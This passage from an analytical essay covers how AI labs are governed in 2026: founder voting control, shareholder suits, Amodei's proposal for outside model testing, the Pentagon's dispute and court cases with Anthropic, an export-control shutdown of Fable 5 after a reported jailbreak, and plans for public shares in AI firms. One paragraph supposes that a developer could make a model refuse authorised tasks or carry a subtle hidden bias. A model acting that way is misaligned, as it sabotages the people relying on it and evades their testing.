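Employees may be a better check on a firm than any committee. OpenAI's staff defeated their board in 2023 without any legal right to, and a large group that refused to work on a dangerous model would be just as hard to ignore. But many employees own shares that would lose value if work stopped, and the most worried are likely to leave first. We also can't tell from two dozen anonymous sources how many of their colleagues would join them.

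### What public shareholders can change

According to Anthropic's prospectus, new shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. The founders' economic stake is far smaller than their voting power. The seven founders have around 240 million shares each, or 1.7 billion together, which is about a tenth of the company. This assumes a total of about 17 billion shares, based on Lichtenberg's figures, in which 846.8 million shares make up about 5 per cent.

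Ordinary shareholders would decide a general vote in two situations. If most of the founders cannot agree, the votes of their special share follow the split among ordinary shareholders. The special share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it. The trust's share does not expire, so the trustees would still choose most of the board. OpenAI's foundation will also keep its sole right to appoint directors after a listing, as long as it holds its special shares.

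Investors can still put pressure on a company by selling its shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's duty to balance profit against the public benefit could lead some investors to discount the stock. A lower share price would make it more expensive to raise money and to pay staff in shares, so it would affect managers even though nobody could vote them out.

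Investors do not seem to mind founder control itself. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in America in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980 such companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of the most promising companies may be able to demand control, so the difference need not mean that founder control makes companies better.

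Shareholders have more power in court than at the annual meeting. A listed company that misleads investors about its safety practices can face a securities suit. Delaware law also lets shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit, if together they own 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's first closing price of about $97, $2 million worth is roughly 20,600 shares, a small holding for a pension fund. A fund that thought Anthropic too cautious could also sue under this provision. People harmed by a model cannot use it unless they own shares. Judges will usually defer to directors who were well informed and had no personal interest in the decision.

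## Government power over which models are released and how they are used

Foundations, trustees and shareholders restrain a lab from within, but they don't answer to voters. Two groups would leave the labs in private hands but give the state authority over their models. One wants officials to be able to keep a dangerous model off the market. The other wants the armed forces to be able to use a model for any lawful purpose, even if its developer objects. Anthropic was central to both debates in 2026. It asked for a law that would let officials block dangerous models, and it went to court after refusing a demand to allow all lawful military use of its own.

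### Amodei's proposal for testing and blocking models

Anthropic had previously focused on transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote in June that he had not wanted stricter rules sooner because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take. He thought a detailed law would probably have missed the worst of them while creating pointless work. Mythos convinced him that models had become strategically important, and he expected biological risks to follow.

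His model is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The main parts of the proposal are these:

1. A qualified outsider tests every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three.
2. The government can block or reverse a release if the assessment shows an unacceptable risk. It may use this power only for those four risks, and the law must guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.
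3. The tester is either a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.
4. Developers protect their models' parameters from theft, regularly try to break into their own systems, and promptly report safety incidents in the four areas.

Amodei would keep tougher measures in reserve, in case AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

The power to block a release would come too late to address some of the risk from automated research, because a lab can use a model to automate its own research months before selling it. The tester would have to examine the model before the lab's staff began to rely on it. Amodei's November proposal for speed limits deals with this danger more directly. No one can reverse the release of an open-weight model either, because people who have downloaded it can keep running it.

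Aviation is also an imperfect example. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of those planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Amodei asks for outside testers, which is better, but if each lab can choose and pay its tester, lenient testers will get the most business. The government could avoid this by assigning the testers.

### The charge of regulatory capture

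Sacks, the investor Gavin Baker and others accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture. Axios predicted that the June proposal would revive this charge and the complaint about doom marketing. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic already employs people who test models for these dangers, and officials would probably ask it to help write the tests. It also plans to put substantial money behind its legislative proposal.

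Amodei thinks people worry about AI because the risks are real, and he rejects the idea that it has a marketing problem. The threshold in the June proposal would exempt developers that train only modest models, which is consistent with his reply to Sacks about smaller competitors. Amodei also wrote that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies.

A rule that benefits its sponsor can still be a good rule. DuPont, the largest maker of the gases that damage the ozone layer, came to support international limits on them in the late 1980s, when it expected to sell the substitutes, and the limits benefited both DuPont and the ozone layer. The administration that would have held the new power in June had spent more than three months trying to drive Anthropic out of federal business. A company looking for a friendly regulator would hardly have chosen that moment,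 though a later administration might be friendlier.

Developers of open-weight models have the most to lose from the tests. A closed lab can reduce the risk of cyberattacks by monitoring its customers and cutting off suspicious ones, but nobody can do this with a downloaded model. If the tests took account of such safeguards, a closed model could pass while an equally capable open one failed. That might be the right decision on safety grounds, but it would also remove some of Anthropic's cheapest competition. Because closed labs would benefit commercially, Congress should hear the argument for it from somebody else.

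### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the best account of what went wrong. Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits, because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or switch off a model after delivering it.

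In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to its internal AI platform and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people, and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

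Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he would not let a supplier hold a veto. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

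Amodei refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, his statement would have forced Amazon and Google to choose between the Pentagon and a company they partly owned. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon.

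Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and the Pentagon set a 180-day limit for removing Claude. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memorandum justifying the label, sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws that must be challenged in different courts, so Anthropic sued twice on 9 March. In April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the label while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war.

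On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Hegseth had misused a 2010 law on the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a military system. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but found nothing in that law to justify banning contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

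Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the other law, which dates from 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing tasks the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority thought the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in Claude, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

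The two rulings are less contradictory than they look. Judge Lin relied on evidence that Anthropic cannot change a model that the Pentagon already has. But Anthropic trains the next model and could in principle make it refuse certain military tasks. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it and would probably notice an outright refusal, though a subtle bias would be harder to find. This risk is a good reason to test carefully or buy from another company, but it does not justify barring an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude to write its marketing emails.

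On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, with the request still pending, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work.

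### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The Pentagon's best argument is that voters who dislike how the army uses AI can replace the president and the Congress that writes the laws and pays for the weapons, but they cannot vote out Dario Amodei. Company limits could also cause practical problems. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said at a December meeting that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. No commander would want to make that call during an attack. If five suppliers each had a different list of forbidden uses, officers would also have to remember whose rules applied to which system. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to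 an essential supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic's best reply is that limiting the government to "lawful" uses offers little protection where the law is out of date. American agencies can buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers. Until recently nobody could analyse such data closely for an entire population, so Congress never had to decide whether the government should. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the executive branch makes that decision by itself, perhaps in secret. Amodei adds that a fully automated drone army might obey an illegal order that soldiers could refuse. On this view, a supplier that declines to help leaves such questions open until elected representatives decide them.

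The Pentagon is right that a contractor should not approve individual operations, but this describes Anthropic's position poorly. Anthropic's two limits were general, the government knew about them in advance, and agencies had worked under them for more than a year. A company's refusal to sell is also not a veto while others are willing to, and Hegseth said he had many other suppliers.

However, this answer depends on competition between labs. If one lab had a model that no rival could match, its refusal would deny an elected government the capability, and the case for compelling the lab would be much stronger. Market concentration therefore matters here even to people who are not concerned about prices.

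Congress could settle most of the dispute. Amodei proposes a ban on fully autonomous weapons within the United States, an end to bulk surveillance using purchased data, and rules that give courts and legislators oversight of autonomous weapons. If Congress adopted these proposals, the contract clauses would matter much less. If it debated and rejected them, Anthropic could still turn down the work but could no longer say it was waiting for Congress to address the issues.

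### What the government can compel

Procurement is the government's simplest tool. Like any large customer, the government can set terms and buy elsewhere. The supply-chain laws also let it exclude a product from contractors' sensitive work, but they do not stop a bank or a hospital from buying it. Before excluding a product under the 2010 law, officials must determine in writing that no less intrusive measure would work. They must also notify Congress.

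The Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to accept defence contracts and fulfil them before other orders. It would cover a demand that Anthropic reserve computing capacity for the Pentagon. It is much less clear that officials could use it to make a company sell on terms it does not offer anyone, or train a different model. The government has not tried this with Anthropic. Judge Lin noted that the threat to use the Act undermined the Pentagon's case, because Hegseth had been prepared to call the company essential to national security days before he called it a danger.

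Export controls reach further than either, because they apply to a company's private customers. The administration used them in June, shortly after promising a voluntary system.

### The executive order and the Fable 5 directive

In June, Trump signed a slightly modified version of an executive order that the White House had pulled back in late May. The order's voluntary 30-day process includes classified tests and protection for trade secrets, according to The Cairo Review. Several AI executives reportedly believe the government now expects early access and regular consultation about major launches. Poynton seems to have been right when he warned that a voluntary review would soon stop feeling voluntary.

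On 12 June Anthropic announced that the government had ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 for the general public. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, presumably because it could not quickly check everyone's nationality. Officials believed they had learned of a jailbreak, a method of getting around the model's safeguards. Anthropic thought the weakness was minor and common to other models. The restriction was temporary.

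Press reports cited by The Cairo Review suggest that Amazon's cloud division had alerted officials to the problem. Amazon may have acted only out of caution, but it also competes with Anthropic, and supporters of antitrust enforcement would worry about any company that can help get a rival's product withdrawn.

The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes from press reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, probably acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. This law lets his department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has sent many such letters about chips and chipmaking equipment for particular Chinese customers. The Anthropic order was far broader, since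 it applied even to a French engineer in Boston.

Just Security could not tell why the government had singled out Anthropic. The choice became harder to explain in July, when a British agency reportedly suspected similar weaknesses in an OpenAI model. Because the letter was secret, the public could not judge whether the danger was real.

The episode also changes the argument about Amodei's proposal, because Fable's customers learned in June that the government can already block models, which is the power critics of licensing fear. A statute that defined the risks, required outside tests and protected against favouritism might restrain officials more than present law does, provided that Congress also stopped them from using export controls to get around it.

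### Soft nationalisation

The idea behind soft nationalisation is that a government can obtain cyber capabilities, assured military access and secrecy from rivals through contracts, reporting rules and export controls, while investors keep paying for the chips. A takeover would raise difficult questions about compensation, intellectual property and the constitution. State control therefore grows gradually as each new concern arises, while the company formally remains private.

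These obstacles to a takeover are serious in ordinary times, so they are more likely to prevent one in the next few years than in an emergency. A government that believed superintelligence was months away might regard a trillion-dollar compensation bill as a minor problem. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, already mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with artificial superintelligence.

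The Cairo Review expects American control to increase in three stages:

1. In the visibility stage, labs report on their models, computing clusters and incidents, submit to evaluations and meet security requirements.
2. Conditional permission gives officials access to training runs and a say over some releases, over who may use a model and over whether a lab may publish its parameters.
3. With operational integration, labs develop models in classified programmes and secure facilities, depend on defence contracts, and receive chips and electricity with government priority.

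Formal nationalisation would follow only if these failed or a crisis intervened.

Events since June fit the first stage best. The administration's Super Intelligence Force told labs in October to report incidents, and six companies have promised to hire auditors. But the accord behind those audits is not legally binding, whereas Biden's 2023 order made reporting compulsory, so the American government may now have a weaker legal right to information than it had three years ago. The Fable order belongs to the second stage, but it was temporary. OpenAI apparently decided on its own to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra.

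Parts of the third stage came first. Claude was in use on classified systems well before the government restricted the release of any model, and Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency. The stages are therefore more useful as a list of methods than as a timetable. They also overstate how united the government is. In 2026 the Pentagon was expelling Anthropic while the NSA was adopting its newest model.

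The article also names four triggers that could push Washington towards the third stage or beyond.

- *A model crosses a recognised danger threshold*, especially if its own developer thinks general release unsafe. Mythos was an early case. In November many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly doubted that their strongest models could be released safely, which comes close to such an admission.
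- *The government loses sight of a major advance.* Labs that keep their best models for internal use make this more likely, but there is no public evidence that it has happened.
- *The armed forces come to depend on frontier models.* The Pentagon gave itself about six months to replace Claude, so it depended on the model a good deal but thought it could manage without it.
- *A geopolitical shock*, such as a Chinese breakthrough. No public event since June clearly qualifies.

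The first trigger is thus at least partly present, and the third arguably is too. Yet Trump spent the late summer resisting controls proposed in Congress and then announced a voluntary accord. The Cairo Review had expected the Fable affair to strengthen the case for formal review and clearer powers. The affair may still do so when Democrats take over Congress in January, though Trump could veto their bills. So far, his dislike of regulation has mattered more than the theory allows for.

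### How China steers its labs

China already has much of what the theory predicts for America. Its officials register models and guide labs informally, and they can also use data rules and cybersecurity reviews. The central government presses state-owned companies to invest in computing power. The current five-year plan provides for public purchasing and leasing of computing services, model evaluation, and national monitoring. A lab that wants chips and government customers has good reason to cooperate before officials order it to.

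The Cairo Review argues that seizing companies such as DeepSeek or Moonshot could destroy what Chinese officials value in them. Either company would be worth much less to Beijing if its best engineers left and the rest spent their time writing reports for superiors. A 2025 law on the private economy reaffirmed that private firms have a place in the Chinese system, but it would offer a lab little protection in a real conflict with the state.

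Beijing might act more harshly if an indispensable lab resisted instructions, if a model caused a serious security or political incident, or if war over Taiwan seemed close. It might also do so if American labs crossed a dangerous threshold first, or if Chinese labs moved their training to foreign data centres beyond Beijing's control. Even then, the article predicts stricter licensing, more party officials inside the company and closer control of its computing power before any transfer of ownership.

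The article contrasts Chinese labs with Anthropic and OpenAI, finding no evidence that the Chinese labs are deeply involved in their country's military industry. Such links would be secret, so this is weak evidence that they do not exist. But it helps correct the American habit of treating every Chinese lab as part of the state. Chinese analysts make the same mistake about American labs when they take the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as proof that those labs have become part of a military project. Each government can then use the other's controls to justify adding more of its own.

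American AI companies face less predictable officials than Chinese companies do, but the largest difference is that they have far better means of resisting the government. Anthropic published its refusal, sued the defence department in two courts, won in one, and continued to work with other parts of the government, which no Chinese lab could expect to do.

Unpredictability also hurts American AI firms commercially. Foreign customers learned in June that the US government could cut off access to an American model without notice or a public explanation. A Brazilian bank that had built its customer service on Fable 5 would have had good reason to keep a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers, where neither the American nor the Chinese government could switch it off.

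## The case for giving the public shares in AI firms

A government can control an AI model without owning any of the company that built it, but that control pays citizens nothing if the company becomes hugely profitable. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, and President Trump, a Republican, both proposed giving the public shares. Sanders called on 1 June for the public to own half of the largest AI companies. Four days later, Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

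### The proposals of 2026

Trump seems to have got the idea from OpenAI. PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) relays reports that the two sides had been talking for more than a year, and that Sam Altman had suggested using OpenAI shares to start a fund for all citizens. OpenAI had published a plan for such a "Public Wealth Fund" in April, in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). According to *OpenAI proposes robot taxes, wealth fund, four-day work week*, AI companies would supply part of the starting capital, and the fund would invest in AI firms and a wide range of other businesses.

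In July the Financial Times reported that Altman had discussed giving the government 5 per cent of OpenAI, a stake then worth about $42.6 billion. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* adds that OpenAI executives suggested that Anthropic, Google and Meta make similar gifts.

Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June, is the only one of these plans with a legal text. It covers companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI models, data centres, AI chips or advanced robotics.

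| | Trump's idea | OpenAI's proposal | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of stake | Not stated | Reportedly 5% | 50% |
| Voting rights | Not stated | Not stated | Full votes and board seats |
| How the public gets the shares | Companies volunteer them | Companies donate them | A compulsory tax, paid in new shares |
| Who holds them | Undecided | A national fund | A Treasury fund under a seven-member commission |
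| Who gets the money | Undecided, perhaps citizens directly | Every citizen | Everyone in the country, through payments and public services |

The administration has not settled how a public stake would work. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put the shares into Trump Accounts, the new investment accounts for children (Fortune (2026)). Vice President JD Vance said that Trump preferred "pre-distribution" to handing out cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50 percent public ownership*. The term usually means giving people assets before the profits arrive. In early July Trump hinted at a "contribution" from the firms but gave few details (Chow (2026), *Trump hints at public ‘contribution’ from US AI firms, sparking speculation*). The Congressional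 Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), dated 28 August, notes that the White House had published no terms as of July.

OpenAI is the only firm known to have offered shares. Anthropic has supported national wealth funds with stakes in AI as a general policy but, according to CNBC, had not discussed a stake with the administration. Elon Musk has called for a "universal high income", paid by federal cheque, as the answer to unemployment caused by AI. Such payments would not require shares in his company. Google and Meta are not known to have agreed to OpenAI's suggestion.

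Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described Sanders's bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse when that Congress ends in January. Sanders can then reintroduce it under Democratic majorities, though Trump could veto it.

### Money, influence and public acceptance

Public shares are meant to spread the profits of AI firms and give the public a say in what the companies do. Some supporters, including people in the industry, also hope that owning shares will make voters more willing to accept AI. Non-voting shares can spread the profits and may win acceptance, but they give their owners no say.

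Two of the administration's existing deals show that a government can get a financial stake in a company without much influence over it, or the reverse. In August 2025 the administration took about 10 per cent of Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting subsidies already promised to the chipmaker. The public gains if the share price rises, but the government agreed to take no board seat and to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. At U.S. Steel the government holds a "golden share", which IANS's *US bill seeks 50% stake in AI companies* (2026) describes as a condition for approving the company's sale to Nippon Steel. It lets the government veto some company decisions but pays the public nothing.

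Even with ordinary voting shares, a small public stake would bring little influence, because founders already hold most of the votes at companies such as Anthropic and Meta.

Wilkins and Tucker (2026) are most concerned with public influence over companies in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, an article in the left-wing magazine The Nation. They think critics who call Trump's stakes in companies socialism overlook the civic benefits of those stakes, and they ask whether the public will get "any meaningful say" in how a few companies change work and public debate. They criticize the administration for making deals with more than two dozen companies with almost no public discussion. They cite Volkswagen and Renault as firms where public shareholders have helped keep jobs at home.

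Volkswagen's experience only partly supports the case for public shares. The German state of Lower Saxony has a fifth of the company's votes, and a special law makes that enough to block major decisions. This has probably protected German factories. But the state also had two seats on the supervisory board while Volkswagen was cheating on emissions tests, and its directors did not stop the fraud. A public director can much more easily defend an interest that everyone in the room understands, such as a local plant, than discover something that engineers are hiding, and many AI risks are closer to the emissions case.

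Public acceptance of AI matters to politicians as well as companies. Lichtenberg describes months of attacks on AI companies from Trump's own supporters over jobs, copyright and the power of a few technologists. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. If public shares did make voters friendlier to AI, voters might also become less willing to support a safety rule that lowered the share price. That would depend a good deal on how much money people received.

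### What five per cent would pay

Anthropic's investors valued it at $965 billion in June. Five per cent of that is about $48 billion, or roughly $140 for each of some 342 million US residents. This is a one-off paper value, and nobody receives cash unless the fund sells shares or the company pays dividends. Sanders's bill would have the fund pay out 5 per cent of its value each year, before running costs. The table applies that rate to both stakes, then shows the effect of halving the share price.

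| Per US resident | 5% of Anthropic | 50% of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Value on paper | $141 | $1,411 |
| Yearly payment | $7 | $71 |
| Value after the price halves | $71 | $705 |
| Yearly payment after the price halves | $3.50 | $35 |

Under the bill, the fall would reduce people's payments gradually, because the bill bases each year's payment on the average of the fund's month-end values. If the price halved midway through the year, that year's payment from a 50 per cent stake would be about $53.

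Finding the cash is a bigger problem than the price. Anthropic would have to pay its shareholders about $48 billion a year in total for any public stake to earn 5 per cent in dividends, because dividends are paid in proportion to holdings. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was only about a third of that, and it was making a loss. Under the bill, payments must not require the fund to sell shares. The fund would have to either sell some by choice, giving up votes each time, or pay people much less than 5 per cent until the companies became profitable.

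Sanders hopes for larger sums because his bill covers far more than one company. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* puts the yearly payment at more than $1,000 a person, and 5 per cent of $7 trillion is about $1,020 each. But half of Anthropic and half of OpenAI were together worth only about $0.9 trillion in June. Most of the money would have to come from chipmakers, data centres and the AI businesses of larger companies, so the payment would depend more on the price of chips than on which laboratory built the best model.

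The same release claims that if values fell, "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government." This is true only in that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. A fund that owns half of a company bears half of any fall in the company's value, and smaller payments from the fund would hurt households that had come to rely on them.

### How the Sanders bill would work

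*An End to AI Competition?*, from the centre-right American Action Forum, explains the mechanism with a company that has 100 shares. The company would give the fund 100 new shares, making the fund owner of half the company. Because the company would receive no money for them, its total value would stay the same and each existing share would lose half its value. An investor's 10 per cent stake would shrink to 5 per cent.

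The bill also taxes every later issue of shares, including those that companies grant to staff, although Sanders calls the tax one-time. For each share a company sold to raise money, it would have to give the fund another for free. To raise $81 billion in its November listing, Anthropic would have had to give the fund stock worth another $81 billion, which is a heavy burden in an industry that depends on raising capital.

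The bill solves the problem of voting rights by giving the fund half of every class of share, whatever a company's charter says. At Anthropic, the founders' share of general votes would fall from 50.1 per cent to about 25 per cent, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to share its power to choose most of the board. With exactly half of the votes, the fund could block any proposal, and it could pass its own if a few other shareholders agreed or did not vote.

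Seven commissioners would cast those votes. The president would choose them from lists supplied by the leaders of the House and Senate, with at most four from one party, and could dismiss them only for misconduct or neglect. They could not own shares in the companies, and they could not work for them for five years after leaving. Since 2020, the Supreme Court has struck down similar protections against dismissal for the heads of two agencies, so a president might be able to replace the commissioners anyway.

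The fund's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and solvency, even at the expense of other shareholders, who could not sue them for it. Investors would surely pay less for shares in such a company. The $7 trillion estimate is based on current valuations, so it leaves out the bill's effect on them.

American Action Forum's main competition objection is that one owner would have directors with the same goals in every rival company. Federal law normally bars a person from sitting on the boards of two competitors. The bill forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate competing firms, but this makes it hard to give Americans what Sanders wants them to have, "the ability to slow it down". If the commission told every lab to train more slowly, it would be coordinating competitors, and if it told only one, the others would overtake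 that lab. A law that set a pace for the whole industry would avoid this problem without requiring public shares.

The bill would also require companies to separate their AI business from any other business within 90 days, and would bar entities in other lines of business from holding shares in it. Read literally, this would make Amazon and Google sell their stakes in Anthropic, which were worth around $480 billion at the first closing price in November. The Justice Department proposed in November 2024 that Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic, as a remedy in the case over its search monopoly, but withdrew the demand in March 2025. A forced sale could depress the value of the public's shares.

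The scheme might not survive in court. Huddleston and DeHaven cite the law professor Ilya Somin, who regards it as a seizure of private property without the compensation the Fifth Amendment requires. Congress has wide powers to tax, but the Constitution requires it to divide a direct tax on property among the states by population. That is probably why the bill calls its levy an excise on AI activity, though judges may not accept that label for a levy of half the company.

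### Alaska's and Norway's oil

Supporters of all these plans cite Alaska, which changed its constitution in 1976 to save part of its oil revenue and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute objects that Alaska and Norway built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled, whereas Sanders would take shares from private owners.

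The bill treats AI as a public resource because companies trained it on humanity's books, songs, code and conversations. This is a good argument that the companies owe somebody something, but a weaker one for these particular payments. Many of the writers are foreign and would get nothing, while an American who never published a word would get as much as a novelist. It also doesn't justify setting the share at half.

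Alaska's fund also has far more money for each person. It holds more than $89 billion, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. That is around $120,000 for each of Alaska's roughly 740,000 residents, compared with $141 per person from a 5 per cent stake in Anthropic. Even so, Alaska's dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. Most of this fall came from the legislature's decisions, not from markets. The legislature decides each year how much of the fund's earnings goes to residents and how much to schools and other services, and a Congress short of money would face the same choice.

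Norway does more to keep its savings out of domestic politics. Its fund invests only abroad and may not own more than 10 per cent of a listed company's votes, so it has little reason to protect a Norwegian firm from a Norwegian regulator. An American fund made up of American AI companies would tie the public's savings to companies that the same government regulates. OpenAI's more diversified version is closer to Norway's in this respect.

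### An owner that also regulates and buys

Huddleston and DeHaven think a government that owns part of a company cannot fairly regulate it or buy from it. Officials may hesitate to enforce a rule that lowers the value of the public's shares, and purchasing departments may prefer the company the state has invested in. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) similarly argues that a 2 per cent stake in a $3 trillion company, worth $60 billion, would give the government a reason to help the company grow.

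The severity of the conflict depends on the size of the public stake. If officials blocked a dangerous model and Anthropic lost a tenth of its June value, a 5 per cent stake would fall by about $5 billion, which the federal government spends in a few hours. A 50 per cent stake would fall by $48 billion, and the fund's yearly payments would also fall. The conflict is therefore mild for the gift that OpenAI discussed and severe for the Sanders bill, although the bill's commissioners would have public safety among their goals.

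Norway has also faced this conflict at home, since the state owns 67 per cent of the oil company Equinor. One ministry holds the shares, while other bodies license the fields and inspect the platforms. This arrangement has worked fairly well for decades, which is evidence against the view that a government can never both own and regulate a company. But it depends on officials not interfering in each other's work, and the Trump administration has acted differently. Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive resign about two weeks before Intel agreed to give the government shares. Huddleston and DeHaven have good reason to doubt that a deal is voluntary when the government also controls a company's contracts, permits and merger reviews.

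Oversight of the Trump administration's corporate stakes is also weak. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) compares them with the 2008 bank rescue, for which Congress created a special inspector general and an oversight panel, but the current stakes have neither. Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, called the stakes "a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund". Only Congress can create such a fund, and it could require a separate manager and published accounts.

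### Rescues and favours

A government that owns shares in a company may be reluctant to let it fail, and lenders who expect a rescue will take more risk. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund's money to rescue an AI company, but it does not stop Congress from using other money, so lenders might still expect a rescue. The federal government never officially guaranteed the debts of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, for example, but lenders assumed that it would pay, and it put about $190 billion into them after 2008.

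The government owned no ordinary shares in either company before the crisis. Lenders expected a rescue because the housing market depended on them, and they might expect the same for a laboratory that the armed forces and much of business relied on, even if the public had no stake in it. A 5 per cent stake would probably make a rescue seem only a little more likely. Intel is a more worrying example. As Wilkins and Tucker note, by July its shares were worth about five times what the government had paid, a paper gain of roughly $100 per resident. Some of the rise may reflect a belief that Washington will not let Intel fail. If so, part of the public's gain depends on an expected rescue that taxpayers might one day have to fund.

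Favouritism seems the most immediate danger of a voluntary scheme. If OpenAI gives the government shares and Anthropic does not, Anthropic's customers may wonder whether the government will favour OpenAI, especially after the Pentagon tried to drive Anthropic out of federal work. American Action Forum expects companies to choose AI suppliers partly by their standing with the White House. The government's stake in Intel has already raised similar doubts. Nvidia, which needs export licences from the government, agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel a few weeks after the government became a shareholder. Nvidia said the administration had nothing to do with the investment, but outsiders have no good way to check.

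OpenAI's suggestion that every leading developer give the same percentage of its shares would reduce favouritism among the largest firms. But a start-up that had given nothing would still have to compete with companies in which the government held shares. Congress could avoid this by applying one rule to every firm above a certain size, and if it wanted only the profits, it could take non-voting shares.

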